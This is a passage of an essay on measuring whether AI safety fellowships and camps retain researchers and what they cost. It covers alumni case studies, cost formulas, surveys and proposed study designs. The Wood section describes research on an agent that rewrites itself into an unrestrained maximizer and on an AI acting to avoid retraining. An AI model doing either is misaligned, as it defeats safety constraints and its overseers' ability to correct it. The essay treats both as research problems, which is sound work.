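| Elliott Thornley | CAIS | Unknown | Training agents to accept shutdown | Alignment |
| Simon Goldstein | CAIS | Unknown | Paper on how humanity might survive AI | Wider AI safety |
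| Jacqueline Harding | CAIS | Unknown | Paper on what AI safety is | Wider AI safety |
| Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini | CAIS | Unknown | The same paper, with Harding | Wider AI safety |
| Angelou, Cooper, Corlouer, Deane, Hoelscher-Obermaier, Howdle, Johnson, Lutz, Mainali, Oldenburg, Pelkey, Soto | PIBBSS | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Barrington, D'Alessandro, Gallow, Hong, Laskowski, Lloyd, Long, Sharadin | CAIS | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

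"Unknown" means that the programs' own pages and the works already discussed don't show whether someone stayed, so it doesn't imply that they left. A patient search of personal websites would probably fill many of the gaps. Six of the 26 (23%) are known to have done some AI safety work since the start of 2025, and the figure would be 100% if everyone marked unknown has too. Only two of the six are coded as alignment.

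The table is also biased toward philosophers, who publish under their own names, while someone who joined a company's alignment team might not publish anything for two years. A funder who relied on papers would therefore underestimate the career changes that some programs set out to achieve. The organizers could get far better information by emailing each participant once.

### Gabriel Weil: a law professor who kept his post

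Weil worked on climate policy before he joined the faculty at Touro's law school in 2022. He had known about AI risk for more than a decade through loose ties to the rationalist and effective altruist communities. But he said in AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024) that he had thought of it as a technical problem and saw no obvious role for himself.

Gabriel Weil was the only lawyer at PIBBSS in 2023. His mentor, Alan Chan of the Canadian AI institute Mila, helped him catch up on the technical questions. Weil found that people without legal training were already discussing liability for AI, but in Touro Law's *Faculty Spotlight Gabriel Weil* he described them as "totally failing to engage with existing tort law doctrine". He taught tort law, so he could contribute almost immediately.

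The move from environmental law was also shorter than it looks. A carbon tax makes a company pay for the harm its emissions do to other people, and liability could make an AI company pay for the risks it imposes on them. Weil said he could in principle have written the same paper about tort law without mentioning AI. That probably helped him at a law school, since colleagues could judge the argument by their usual standards.

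Weil wants courts to award higher punitive damages when the precautions that would have prevented an accident would also have made a catastrophe less likely. Suppose a company could have spent $1 million to make an accident 20% less likely. If the same precautions would also have cut the risk of a catastrophe by 20%, the company should face a large penalty for skipping them. If they would have cut that risk by only 0.1%, the extra penalty should be small. The paper left technical researchers with the problem of estimating how much the precautions would have reduced the risk of a catastrophe, which judges have no way to do but people who study how AI systems fail might.

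After the fellowship, Open Philanthropy gave Weil a grant for a research assistant and travel, and he began teaching a course, "Law and AI". In the spring of 2024 he had only one paper on AI but expected to write more. In June 2025 he published "The Case for AI Liability" in the online magazine AI Frontiers, whose author page, *Gabriel Weil*, describes him as an assistant professor. According to the Institute for Law & AI's page, *Prof Gabriel Weil*, he is now an associate professor at Touro and a non-resident senior fellow at the institute. He also advises legislators and sits on the board of PIBBSS.

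Weil is one of the clearest successes on record under the broadest definition of staying, but he doesn't count under the strictest, because he works on governance and never left his law school. His case also shows how hard it is to tell what a fellowship caused. He had begun to reconsider his role in the years before PIBBSS, so the program may have sped up work he would have done eventually. He is also now a board member, so his view of the program's value is no longer neutral.

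### Cecilia Wood: from self-modifying agents to a funder's topic list

Cecilia Wood studied mathematics and philosophy at Oxford and economics at Edinburgh, and has worked as an investment consultant. According to the London School of Economics page *Cecilia Wood*, she held two AI safety research fellowships, one with PIBBSS in Prague and one in Mexico City, before starting her economics doctorate at the school.

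Wood's PIBBSS project was about agents that can change their own goals or how they make decisions. The standard theory of rational choice, developed by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, describes an agent by a single fixed utility function. Wood found that self-modifying agents need a broader framework. She then asked whether an agent designed to hold back would keep doing so if it could rewrite itself.

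One design of this kind is the quantilizer, which picks at random from the better options instead of always taking the best. Suppose an agent has 100 options and picks at random from the top ten. If the highest-scoring option is a disastrous loophole, the agent takes it only 10% of the time, whereas an ordinary maximizer always would. But suppose another option is to rewrite itself as a maximizer. That would raise its future scores, so it may well rank in the top ten. The agent would then have a 10% chance of rewriting itself at each choice, and a 65% chance of having done so by the tenth. A designer who tested only the first few choices could easily miss this.

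Two years after PIBBSS, Wood wrote *Research Areas in Economic Theory and Game Theory* (2025), the list of economics problems for UK AISI's Alignment Project. One of the problems, an AI system that acts to avoid retraining, is close to her earlier subject, since in both cases an agent's present choices affect what it will want later. There is no public statement that one led to the other.

Wood would count as an economist who went back to economics if she were classified by job title, but as retained if she were classified by her work, because her doctoral research applies economic theory to AI security. Her route may be a good one for a program that wants links between fields. She can tell economists which of their theorems matter for AI, in terms they respect, and through UK AISI her list reached people who could apply for funding. But she is still a student, so a follow-up in five years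 will be more informative than one now. Both fellowships can fairly claim her as an alumna, so a funder who added up the two programs' successes would count her twice.

### Where alumni go

Some people leave their home field for a company. Jan Kirchner, whom PIBBSS's organization features among its alumni, used to study how synapses are arranged in the developing visual cortex. According to Foresight Institute's *Jan Kirchner*, he contributed to weak-to-strong generalization, the method at the center of OpenAI's Fast Grants, and now works on alignment and model safety at Anthropic. In the 2024 MATS survey, one person planned to pause a doctorate indefinitely to join Anthropic. Clay estimated that about 30 of his 647 people worked at frontier AI companies but not on their safety teams.

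Nonprofits employ more of them. Clay found that most alumni still in AI safety worked at one. Others move into government or policy, including people who trained as technical researchers. One MATS alumnus who was considering governance thought the field had a "huge lack" of technical knowledge. Such moves may do a lot of good, but an alignment funder should count them separately, because they don't add to the number of people who can run alignment experiments.

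Alumni who return to a university may do a lot of alignment research or almost none. One MATS alumnus went back to a doctorate at Imperial College and tried to turn an idea from the program into a thesis project. Another took a postdoctoral post on unrelated topics and thought about alignment in their spare time. Both might write "academia" on a form, even though they may spend very different amounts of time on alignment research.

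Alumni also create opportunities for other people. Agustín Martínez Suñé, a 2024 PIBBSS fellow who worked on safety guarantees for AI agents, received a postdoctoral offer as a direct result of the fellowship, according to PIBBSS's review of that year. He also began setting up an AI safety scholarship program for Argentina. In a count of alumni who stayed in the field, he is one person, however many researchers the scholarships bring in.

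### Professors who stay where they are

Yevgeny Liokumovich, the Toronto mathematician who worked on singular learning theory at PIBBSS in 2024, kept his university post. He planned to continue working with researchers who study how networks develop during training, and perhaps to supervise doctoral students in AI safety. PIBBSS treated this as a transition, but an evaluator who looked only for changes of employer would miss it.

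It makes more sense to go by a professor's research time and count him as retained if he spends at least a day a week on alignment, the same rule as for anyone else. The evaluator should also add up the days. Ten professors at one day a week provide as much research time as two full-time researchers, so a program that reports "ten retained" for both groups exaggerates what the professors contribute directly. But professors can also influence what a university's next doctoral students work on, which full-time researchers seldom can.

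Teaching is harder to classify. Suppose a professor does no alignment research but teaches a course on it every spring to 25 students. Over four years, she would introduce 100 people to the subject, more than PIBBSS had trained by mid-2026, though in much less depth. She has kept up her connection with the field, but counting her as retained would group her with people who do alignment research. A program should report "teaches alignment" separately. A program that wants lasting links between fields might reasonably care about that figure most.

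An evaluator can ask for a course's syllabus and check whether students spend at least a few weeks on how to keep AI systems under control. The title alone isn't enough, since a class on law and AI could spend most of a semester on copyright. It also helps to ask whether any student later chose the subject for a thesis, because that is where teaching starts to produce researchers.

### Why people leave

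There is much less evidence about why people leave than about how many stay. Most of it comes from alumni surveys, which people who have left are less likely to answer. Surveys of the field also miss them. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, over 60% of several hundred people in AI safety named a specific project, such as a course or fellowship, as one of the most important influences on their path, but nobody asked people who had gone through the same projects and then returned to their old fields.

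Lack of follow-on funding is the best-supported explanation for why people leave. One MATS alumnus wrote in 2024 that "working with short term grants is too stressful", and another described independent research as grueling and lonesome. Of those who replied, 29% were likewise working independently. PIBBSS fellows also asked in 2024 for more structured support after the program. PIBBSS's affiliate scheme gives some people interim support. According to Principles of Intelligence's *Connecting scientists*, it pays established researchers $6,000 to $10,000 a month for 6 to 12 months. At the top rate for a full year, an affiliate costs $120,000 in stipend alone, so PIBBSS could hardly offer this to all 20 members of a cohort. This evidence doesn't prove that money is the main reason people leave, because nobody has counted how many gave up when a grant ended.

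A shortage of permanent posts makes the funding problem worse. The alumnus who found short grants stressful had been applying for AI safety jobs "for years", limited by personal constraints. In the same survey, 54% of respondents had applied for a job and got past the first round of interviews. Of those who gave details, 64% accepted an offer. The survey also found that 39% of respondents thought job recommendations would help them. Recruiters report that an advertisement for a research post can draw dozens of qualified applicants, while posts in areas like operations may attract fewer than five. A biologist who wants to keep doing research therefore has to compete with many other applicants, often including people who have trained neural networks for years.

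Promotion rules in the home field are the most plausible reason for professors and postdocs to leave alignment, but there is little direct evidence for this. PIBBSS saw academic incentives affect its first fellows' work during the program, but it didn't report that anyone left afterwards because of a hiring or tenure committee. Weil's career is some evidence against this explanation, since he rose from assistant to associate professor while most of his new work was about AI. Law schools may accept such work more readily than most departments, because legal scholars regularly write about new technologies. Papers on language models might count for less in an ecology department, and it would be worth asking some ecologists about this.

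Other people discover that the work doesn't suit them. One MATS alumnus felt out of place in the AI safety community afterward, and wondered whether that was useful to learn. A program shouldn't always count this as a failure. If a neuroscientist finds out in 12 weeks that she dislikes alignment research, she has avoided the much bigger mistake of building a career in it. A program that retains everyone may be choosing only people who were already certain they wanted to do this work.

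Organizers need to know why each person stopped, because the remedies are quite different. Bridge grants would help someone who ran out of money but not someone who lost interest, and a postdoc worried about tenure might benefit more from a publication that her department values than from another six months of pay. Two years after the program, the organizers could ask everyone who spends less than a day a week on alignment which month they stopped, what the main reason was, and whether they had applied for a grant or job in the field beforehand. Someone outside the program should collect the answers, because few people will tell an organizer that the program put them off if that organizer might later write them a reference.

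## Estimating what a program achieved for its cost

A funder who knows which alumni stayed in alignment still needs to know how many of them would have entered the field without the program, and what it cost to bring in the rest. Programs rarely publish either figure. *Do AI safety talent programmes work* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) reviews the public records of 17 programs, including PIBBSS, MATS and the Anthropic Fellows Program. One gave a full cost per outcome, and none compared its alumni with people who had not taken part. A rough calculation can still show a funder which missing number matters most.

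### The formula

*K* = *C* / [*N* × (*p* − *q*) × *Y*]

- *K* is the cost of adding one year of alignment research.
- *C* is the program's total cost.
- *N* is the number of people who start it.
- *p* is the share who do alignment research afterward.
- *q* is the share who would have done so anyway.
- *Y* is the expected number of full-time years from each person who does. One day a week for ten years counts as two years.

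*K* covers only recruitment, so somebody still has to pay the researcher's salary.

### A three-month fellowship for 20 people

PIBBSS paid its 20 fellows $3,000 a month in 2022. The other costs below are assumptions, but the staffing and the six weeks of housing are based on what Nora and Dusan reported for 2023.

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Stipends | 20 fellows, three months, $3,000 a month | $180,000 |
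| Staff (assumed) | 1.5 full-time jobs for a year at $80,000 | $120,000 |
| Retreats (assumed) | Two, with 30 people at $1,000 each | $60,000 |
| Housing and office (assumed) | 20 fellows, six weeks, $500 a week | $60,000 |
| Travel (assumed) | $1,500 for each fellow | $30,000 |
| Total | | $450,000 |

Suppose a program spends $450,000 on 20 fellows. Half of them go on to do alignment research for four years each, but 20% of the fellows would have done so anyway. The program has then added six researchers and 24 years of work, at $18,750 per year of work. If 45% would have done so anyway, it has added one researcher and four years of work, at $112,500 per year.

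The budget affects the estimate much less than *q* does. Doubling every cost except the stipends would raise the first figure from $18,750 to $30,000. A funder with limited time to question an organizer should therefore ask mostly about *q*.

The organizers' own estimate is not a suitable source for *p* − *q*, because the formula counts people who went on to work on alignment, not those who only learned about it. PIBBSS thought it had influenced 12 of 20 fellows in 2022, and using that figure would lower the cost to $9,375 a year.

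### A six-month residency for senior people

At Anthropic's published rates, six months' pay for a resident comes to $175,000 to $250,000. Assume another $50,000 each for staff, computing and travel. Twenty residents would then cost $4.5 million to $6 million, or 10 to 13 times as much as the fellowship. (At the rates MATS pays its residents, it would be 6 to 9 times.)

A year of a senior person's work may be worth more, so the last column shows how many times as valuable that year would have to be for the residency to match the fellowship. Every row assumes four years of work from each person who stays.

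| Fellowship's *p* − *q* | Residency's *p* − *q* | Fellowship, cost per added year | Residency, cost per added year | Senior year must be worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 points | 30 points | $18,750 | $187,500–$250,000 | 10–13 times as much |
| 10 points | 30 points | $56,250 | $187,500–$250,000 | 3.3–4.4 times |
| 5 points | 30 points | $112,500 | $187,500–$250,000 | 1.7–2.2 times |
| 30 points | 10 points | $18,750 | $562,500–$750,000 | 30–40 times |

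The third row is plausible. A selective fellowship may attract young people who were already on their way into the field, while a tenured physicist would probably have stayed in physics without the program. But the physicist's judgment may not carry over to alignment, and her first year there may then be worth no more than a good postdoc's.

### The Center for AI Safety's models

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published a much more detailed version of this calculation in 2023. Its unit is the quality-adjusted research year (QARY). One QARY is a year of work done now, on a subject as relevant as adversarial robustness, by a machine learning research scientist of average ability at their most productive.

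The models multiply each person's research time by weights for their job, ability, subject, productivity and chance of staying in AI, then discount later work. A professor counts as ten research scientists, and a doctoral student as a tenth of a research scientist. The program's benefit is the difference between the total over a person's career with the program and the total without it.

| Program | Cost | QARYs added | QARYs per $1 million |
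|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship, for high school students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| Summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| University student group | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Undergraduate research stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Workshop at NeurIPS | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Social event at NeurIPS | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |

In the model, the social event is about 6,000 times as cost-effective as the Atlas Fellowship. It cost roughly $15 a head, so about 350 people must have come, and each person's attendance for one evening is worth 0.4 QARYs in the model. Most of that value comes from tiny changes in what established researchers work on. If a professor's research becomes more relevant by 0.05, on a scale where adversarial robustness is 1, the gain over ten years is 10 × 0.05 × about 4.5 discounted years, or more than two QARYs.

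That 0.05 is based on judgment rather than measurement. A reader who asked where such numbers came from was told that practitioners had guessed which subjects participants would work on, and CAIS had judged how relevant each subject was. The modelers were open about this, and wanted future evaluators to compare participants' research records with those of a control group. They also calculated that switching between two plausible views of which subjects matter could change a program's estimated benefit a thousandfold.

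Funders can disagree about how much different kinds of research are worth, which is a serious problem when estimating the value of a program that recruits philosophers or biologists. One funder might think a year of decision theory is worth ten years of work on adversarial robustness, and another might think it is worth a month. A cost-effectiveness model can make this disagreement explicit, but it can't determine who is right.

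The estimate also depends heavily on when the research is done. CAIS treats research done next year as 20% less valuable than research done now, because early researchers can shape a young subject. At that rate, a year of research eight years from now is worth about two months of research done today. Someone who instead expects better AI models to make research 20% more useful each year would value it at more than four years. The discount has less effect on the 20-person fellowship, because its alumni would start work soon, but it still raises the cost per added year from $18,750 to about $25,000.

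CAIS said the models should inform its decisions but not determine them. Its current project list, CAIS Field Building, shows the NeurIPS workshop as a past project, while the student scholarship is still available.

### Asking people what influenced them

Another approach is to survey people already in the field. In 2020, Open Philanthropy asked people working on long-term risks what had been important in their path to that work, phrasing the question in several ways to check whether the answers agreed. It ran a similar survey in 2023. The results appear in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, an essay from the funder, which is now called Coefficient Giving.

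The 2023 survey asked people to name the four biggest influences on their careers without giving them a list. Of 329 respondents, 60% named at least one program or organization that the funder's team supported. University groups came first with 82 mentions, followed by 80,000 Hours with 66, while MATS, which was then quite new, had six.

The respondents were describing their own lives, so their answers are reasonable evidence that programs can change careers. But the funder ran the survey and found some of the respondents through organizations that do this kind of recruiting. Both could have inflated the 60%, as the essay acknowledges.

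The survey also can't be used to compare programs, because it leaves out participants who went on to do something else. If university groups had reached 20,000 students and MATS had trained 150 people, the groups' 82 mentions would equal 0.4% of the students they reached, and MATS's six would equal 4% of the people it trained. PIBBSS isn't on the published list of common influences, but the survey mostly covered 2020 to 2022, when PIBBSS had trained only 20 people.

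### Checking publication records

Arb Research's *Impact assessment of AI Safety Camp* (2024) relied less on what participants said. The camp puts newcomers into small project teams for a few weeks. Arb looked up 101 participants from three online camps and found that 21 had published on AI or AI safety for the first time afterward, not counting their camp projects. It then excluded those who already had research experience in AI or a related field, which left eight people (7.9% of the 101) whose careers the camp had plausibly changed.

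A survey gave a wider range. Four of 24 respondents said the camp had been pivotal. That is 17% of respondents, or 1.6% of all 249 people if nobody else would have said so. Arb settled on 5–10%, and on a cost of roughly $12,000 to $30,000 per new researcher. The 20-person fellowship costs $75,000 per added researcher on the assumptions above, though it also pays people for three months of research.

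Arb's method still requires a guess at *q*. Someone with no papers before the camp might have published one without it, especially if they applied because they were planning a career in the field. Arb disclosed that the camp's organizers had commissioned the study and that Arb's directors were alumni of the camp.

In the comments, one of the assessors tried converting the result into QARYs and first got 333 per $1 million. With the same camp results, applying CAIS's discount and counting only half the new researchers cut the estimate to about 75, and allowing three years before people start work would halve that.

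More recent estimates have the same problem with inputs. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety*, a 2026 model of the value of one more researcher, cites a forecast of when AI will match people. One reader found other websites repeating the claim but no sign that the named forecasters had made it. ML4Good, which runs short training camps, published its own assessment in response to Thomas-Walters. ML4Good says the assessment gives a full cost per outcome and a survey response rate, and that it plans to add a comparison group for its next cohort.

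### What the formula leaves out

If a fellow takes a post that an equally good applicant would otherwise have taken, the field gains nothing. If this happens half the time, the fellowship's cost per added year doubles to $37,500. It may happen less often in cross-disciplinary programs than in most others, because an economist who stays in her department and spends a day a week on alignment doesn't take anyone's job.

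MATS director Ryan Kidd replied to Thomas-Walters that the program's main goal is to get talented people into the field as fast as possible, even if they would have arrived eventually. The formula doesn't count this speedup. If the program gets ten fellows into the field six months sooner than they would have entered anyway, it adds five years of work, at a cost of $90,000 a year.

Mentors can learn from fellows. Nora and Dusan heard from one mentor who had learned from a fellow about a decision problem in which Bayesian models are always overconfident. If that fellow had gone straight back to their old field, the formula would have counted no benefit.

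Fellows can also influence other people in their home fields. Three of the 2022 fellows were writing an introduction to AI risk for physicists and biologists. If it persuaded one reader to spend four years on alignment, it would increase the fellowship's 24 years by a sixth.

Good mentors are harder to find than money, which is becoming less scarce. According to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*, donors gave around $9 million to AI safety in 2017, while Coefficient Giving alone gave over $400 million in 2025. Suppose a program's mentors spend 90 minutes a week on each of 20 fellows for 12 weeks, and 14 of the mentors also spend a full week at a retreat. That takes 920 hours, or nearly half a working year. If a mentor's research is worth ten times a fellow's, the program has used the equivalent of 4.6 fellow-years. That loss is small if the program adds 24 fellow-years, but it exceeds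 the benefit if the program adds only four.

The formula counts every added year as good. Some readers of these analyses disagree. They argue that safety research has sometimes done harm, or question why someone who has spent ten years feeding the homeless should switch to AI safety.

PIBBSS suspected that much of its value would come from a few exceptional people. In 2023, one mentor gave a fellow a 20% chance of surpassing everyone else in alignment. Suppose one fellow in 50 eventually achieves 100 times as much as each of the others. Those exceptional fellows would account for about two-thirds of what the program achieved over many years. But about two-thirds of 20-person cohorts would include no such fellow, and those cohorts would achieve only a third of the long-run average. Closing the program after one ordinary summer would therefore probably be a mistake, but a funder who kept it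 going indefinitely in the hope of an exceptional fellow could never find out that it didn't work.

### How little one cohort can show

PIBBSS interviewed about 40 people for its 20 places in 2022, so the 20 or so who were interviewed but not accepted would make a natural comparison group. Suppose that after two years 10 of the 20 fellows were doing alignment research, and 4 of the 20 others were. The gap would be 30 percentage points, as in the worked example, but its 95% confidence interval would run from about 2 to 58 points. The cost per added year could be anything from about $10,000 to nearly $300,000, even if every other number in the estimate were right.

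A smaller effect would usually go unnoticed. If the program raised the share from 30% to 50%, comparing 20 fellows with 20 rejected applicants would have only about a 25% chance of giving a statistically significant result. For an 80% chance, the program would have to raise the share from 30% to about 73%. Following 100 rejected applicants instead of 20 would increase the chance of detecting the rise to 50% from about 25% to about 41%, but adding more applicants soon stops helping much because there are only 20 fellows.

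When a study this small finds a significant effect, its estimate will probably be too large. With groups this size, a gap has to be around 30 points to count as significant, so a true effect of 20 points can reach significance only if it is overestimated by at least half. Organizers would make this worse if they published only their good results.

### Feasible designs

#### Following applicants near the cutoff

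Thomas-Walters proposes comparing the applicants who just got in with those who just missed. Programs already have the applicants' scores, and an evaluator can find most people's later jobs and papers online. Her main outcome is whether someone works full-time on AI safety 18 months after the admission decision. A cross-disciplinary program should instead count anyone who spends at least a day a week on it, so that it includes professors who keep their posts. Past applicants didn't agree to be studied, so the program needs their consent or another legal basis, and should add a consent box to future application forms.

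This design measures the program's effect on borderline applicants. A reader who had worked with ML4Good objected that its camps exist mostly for the best three of about 15 participants, whom the study would never compare with anyone. When another reader asked about rare, very large successes, Thomas-Walters answered that the strongest applicants are the most likely to succeed without help, so the program may make less difference to them. Both may be right, but a funder deciding whether to pay for five more places still needs to know the effect on borderline applicants.

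#### Drawing lots

A lottery removes the worry that the people admitted were better than those rejected. A program could admit its ten clear favorites and draw lots for the other ten places among 20 applicants it can't rank. Kidd objects that mentors are volunteers who choose their own fellows, and that slightly worse choices would waste their time when, in his view, only a few years remain before AI matches people. An organizer could address much of this objection by asking each mentor to name two people they would be equally happy to advise, then tossing a coin to choose between them. Mentors with a strong preference would stay out of the draw.

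Selectors may also be worse at ranking people than they think. Thomas-Walters cites one set of ratings in which a senior researcher looked back at 60 junior researchers. Of the two who had done best, one had first seemed "somewhat above average" and the other "below average".

#### Reading the work blind

A job title doesn't show whether someone's research is good. Eighteen months after the decision, an evaluator could ask each person in both groups for the best thing they have written on alignment since applying, and remove names, acknowledgments and any mention of the program. One reader from alignment and one from the author's home field would then score each piece. Anyone known to have written nothing should score zero, since otherwise a program could improve its average by discouraging its weaker fellows from writing. Two readers of each kind would be better if the budget allows, because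 specialists often disagree about the value of research.

#### Fixing the survey in advance

The organizers should publish the questions, the definition of alignment work and the planned analysis before the cohort starts. This prevents them from switching the definition from "alignment" to "AI safety or security" two years later because it gives a more flattering figure. None of the 17 programs in the audit had published these in advance. Organizers should also write down what the application scores mean, because interviewers can give two people the same score for different reasons.

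A program of this size can't do all this alone. Detecting a rise from 30% to 50% takes about 93 people in each group, so a program that fills ten places a year by lottery would need more than nine years. Five such programs using the same questions could do it in two years. One reader suggested paying rejected applicants $50 each to fill in a survey. Paying all 186 people in both groups would cost $9,300, about 2% of the cost of one 20-person fellowship.
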